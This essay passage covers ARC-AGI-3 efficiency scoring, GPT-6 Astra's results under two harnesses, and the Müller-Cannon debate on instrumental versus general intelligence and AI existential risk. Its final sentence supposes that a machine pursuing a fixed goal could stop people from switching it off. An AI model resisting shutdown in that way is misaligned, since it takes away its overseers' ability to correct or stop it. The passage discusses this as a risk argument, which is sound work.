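ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests, gave the games to about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. An AI that needs more actions is less efficient. Chollet says the scoring is meant to discount brute-force attempts, gives more credit for harder levels, and was inspired by a measure used in robot navigation. Under that measure, a robot that takes a route twice as long as necessary to its goal gets half marks.

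At launch, every leading model scored below 1% on the test, R&D World reports. On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private set of games. ARC Prize used two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

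| Harness | Reasoning effort | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 35.2% | $49,791 |
| Standard | Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Provider Adapter | None | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Provider Adapter | High | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Provider Adapter | Maximum | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected action efficiency to keep separating humans from AI. It now says that leading models generally play about as efficiently as a person once they understand a game.

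With two harnesses, it is unclear which system the score describes. The Standard harness compares companies' models more fairly, while the Provider Adapter shows what Astra can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) made the same argument for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings available to all users but not harnesses that contain knowledge of the test.

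His rule keeps priors out of the score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a "Human Intelligence Harness", which has as much human intelligence as possible built in and scored 95.3% on the public demonstration games in April 2026. The people who built the harness deserve much of the credit for that result.

Counting actions doesn't measure how much a system computes between them. A system could consider a million possibilities before each move without raising its count. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* therefore also plots scores against cost, which brings back Hanson's problem of pricing resources. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, but it estimates that the electricity their brains used would have cost less than a tenth of a cent, roughly 19,000 times less.

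ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they test breadth only within a narrow kind of problem.

### Given goals and chosen goals

These measures score a system on how well it reaches goals that something else has set. An ARC-AGI-3 player has to work out the goal of each game, but gets no credit for deciding that the goal isn't worth pursuing. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) call the ability to reach given goals instrumental intelligence. They contrast it with human-like general intelligence, which also lets an agent reflect on its goals.

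Müller and Cannon use the distinction between general and instrumental intelligence against an argument that AI could threaten human existence. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a forum post announcing their paper, gives the argument's two premises. The first is that artificial superintelligence is possible and would be beyond human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. Müller and Cannon hold that the first premise needs general intelligence, while the second is true only of instrumental intelligence, so "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. They say that if the word has the same meaning in both premises, at least one premise is false.

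The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He analyzed the concepts involved and concluded that the standard argument still holds.

The orthogonality thesis allows for agents that reflect on their goals. Such an agent has to judge its goals by some standard, and it may use the goals it already has. In an online discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, one of the two said that they might be assuming that reflection doesn't produce random results. But results that aren't random can still depend on where the agent started. Müller and Cannon need the stronger claim that reflection would lead very different agents away from dangerous goals.

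Their distinction is more convincing as a point about the word "intelligence". People often count the ability to question a goal as part of intelligence, and optimization power leaves it out. But when the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that no machine could be intelligent, Yudkowsky asked about a program that rewrites itself, flies to Alpha Centauri and builds a Dyson sphere. He thought any sensible use of the word had to include such a program, even if it never questioned its goal.

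Müller and Cannon accept that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, but they say the damage wouldn't come from superintelligence. That claim is hard to defend if the system can optimize across many domains. Kasparov didn't have to reflect on the value of chess to see that he could kick the computer off the table, and a machine pursuing a fixed goal could likewise find ways to stop people from switching it off.
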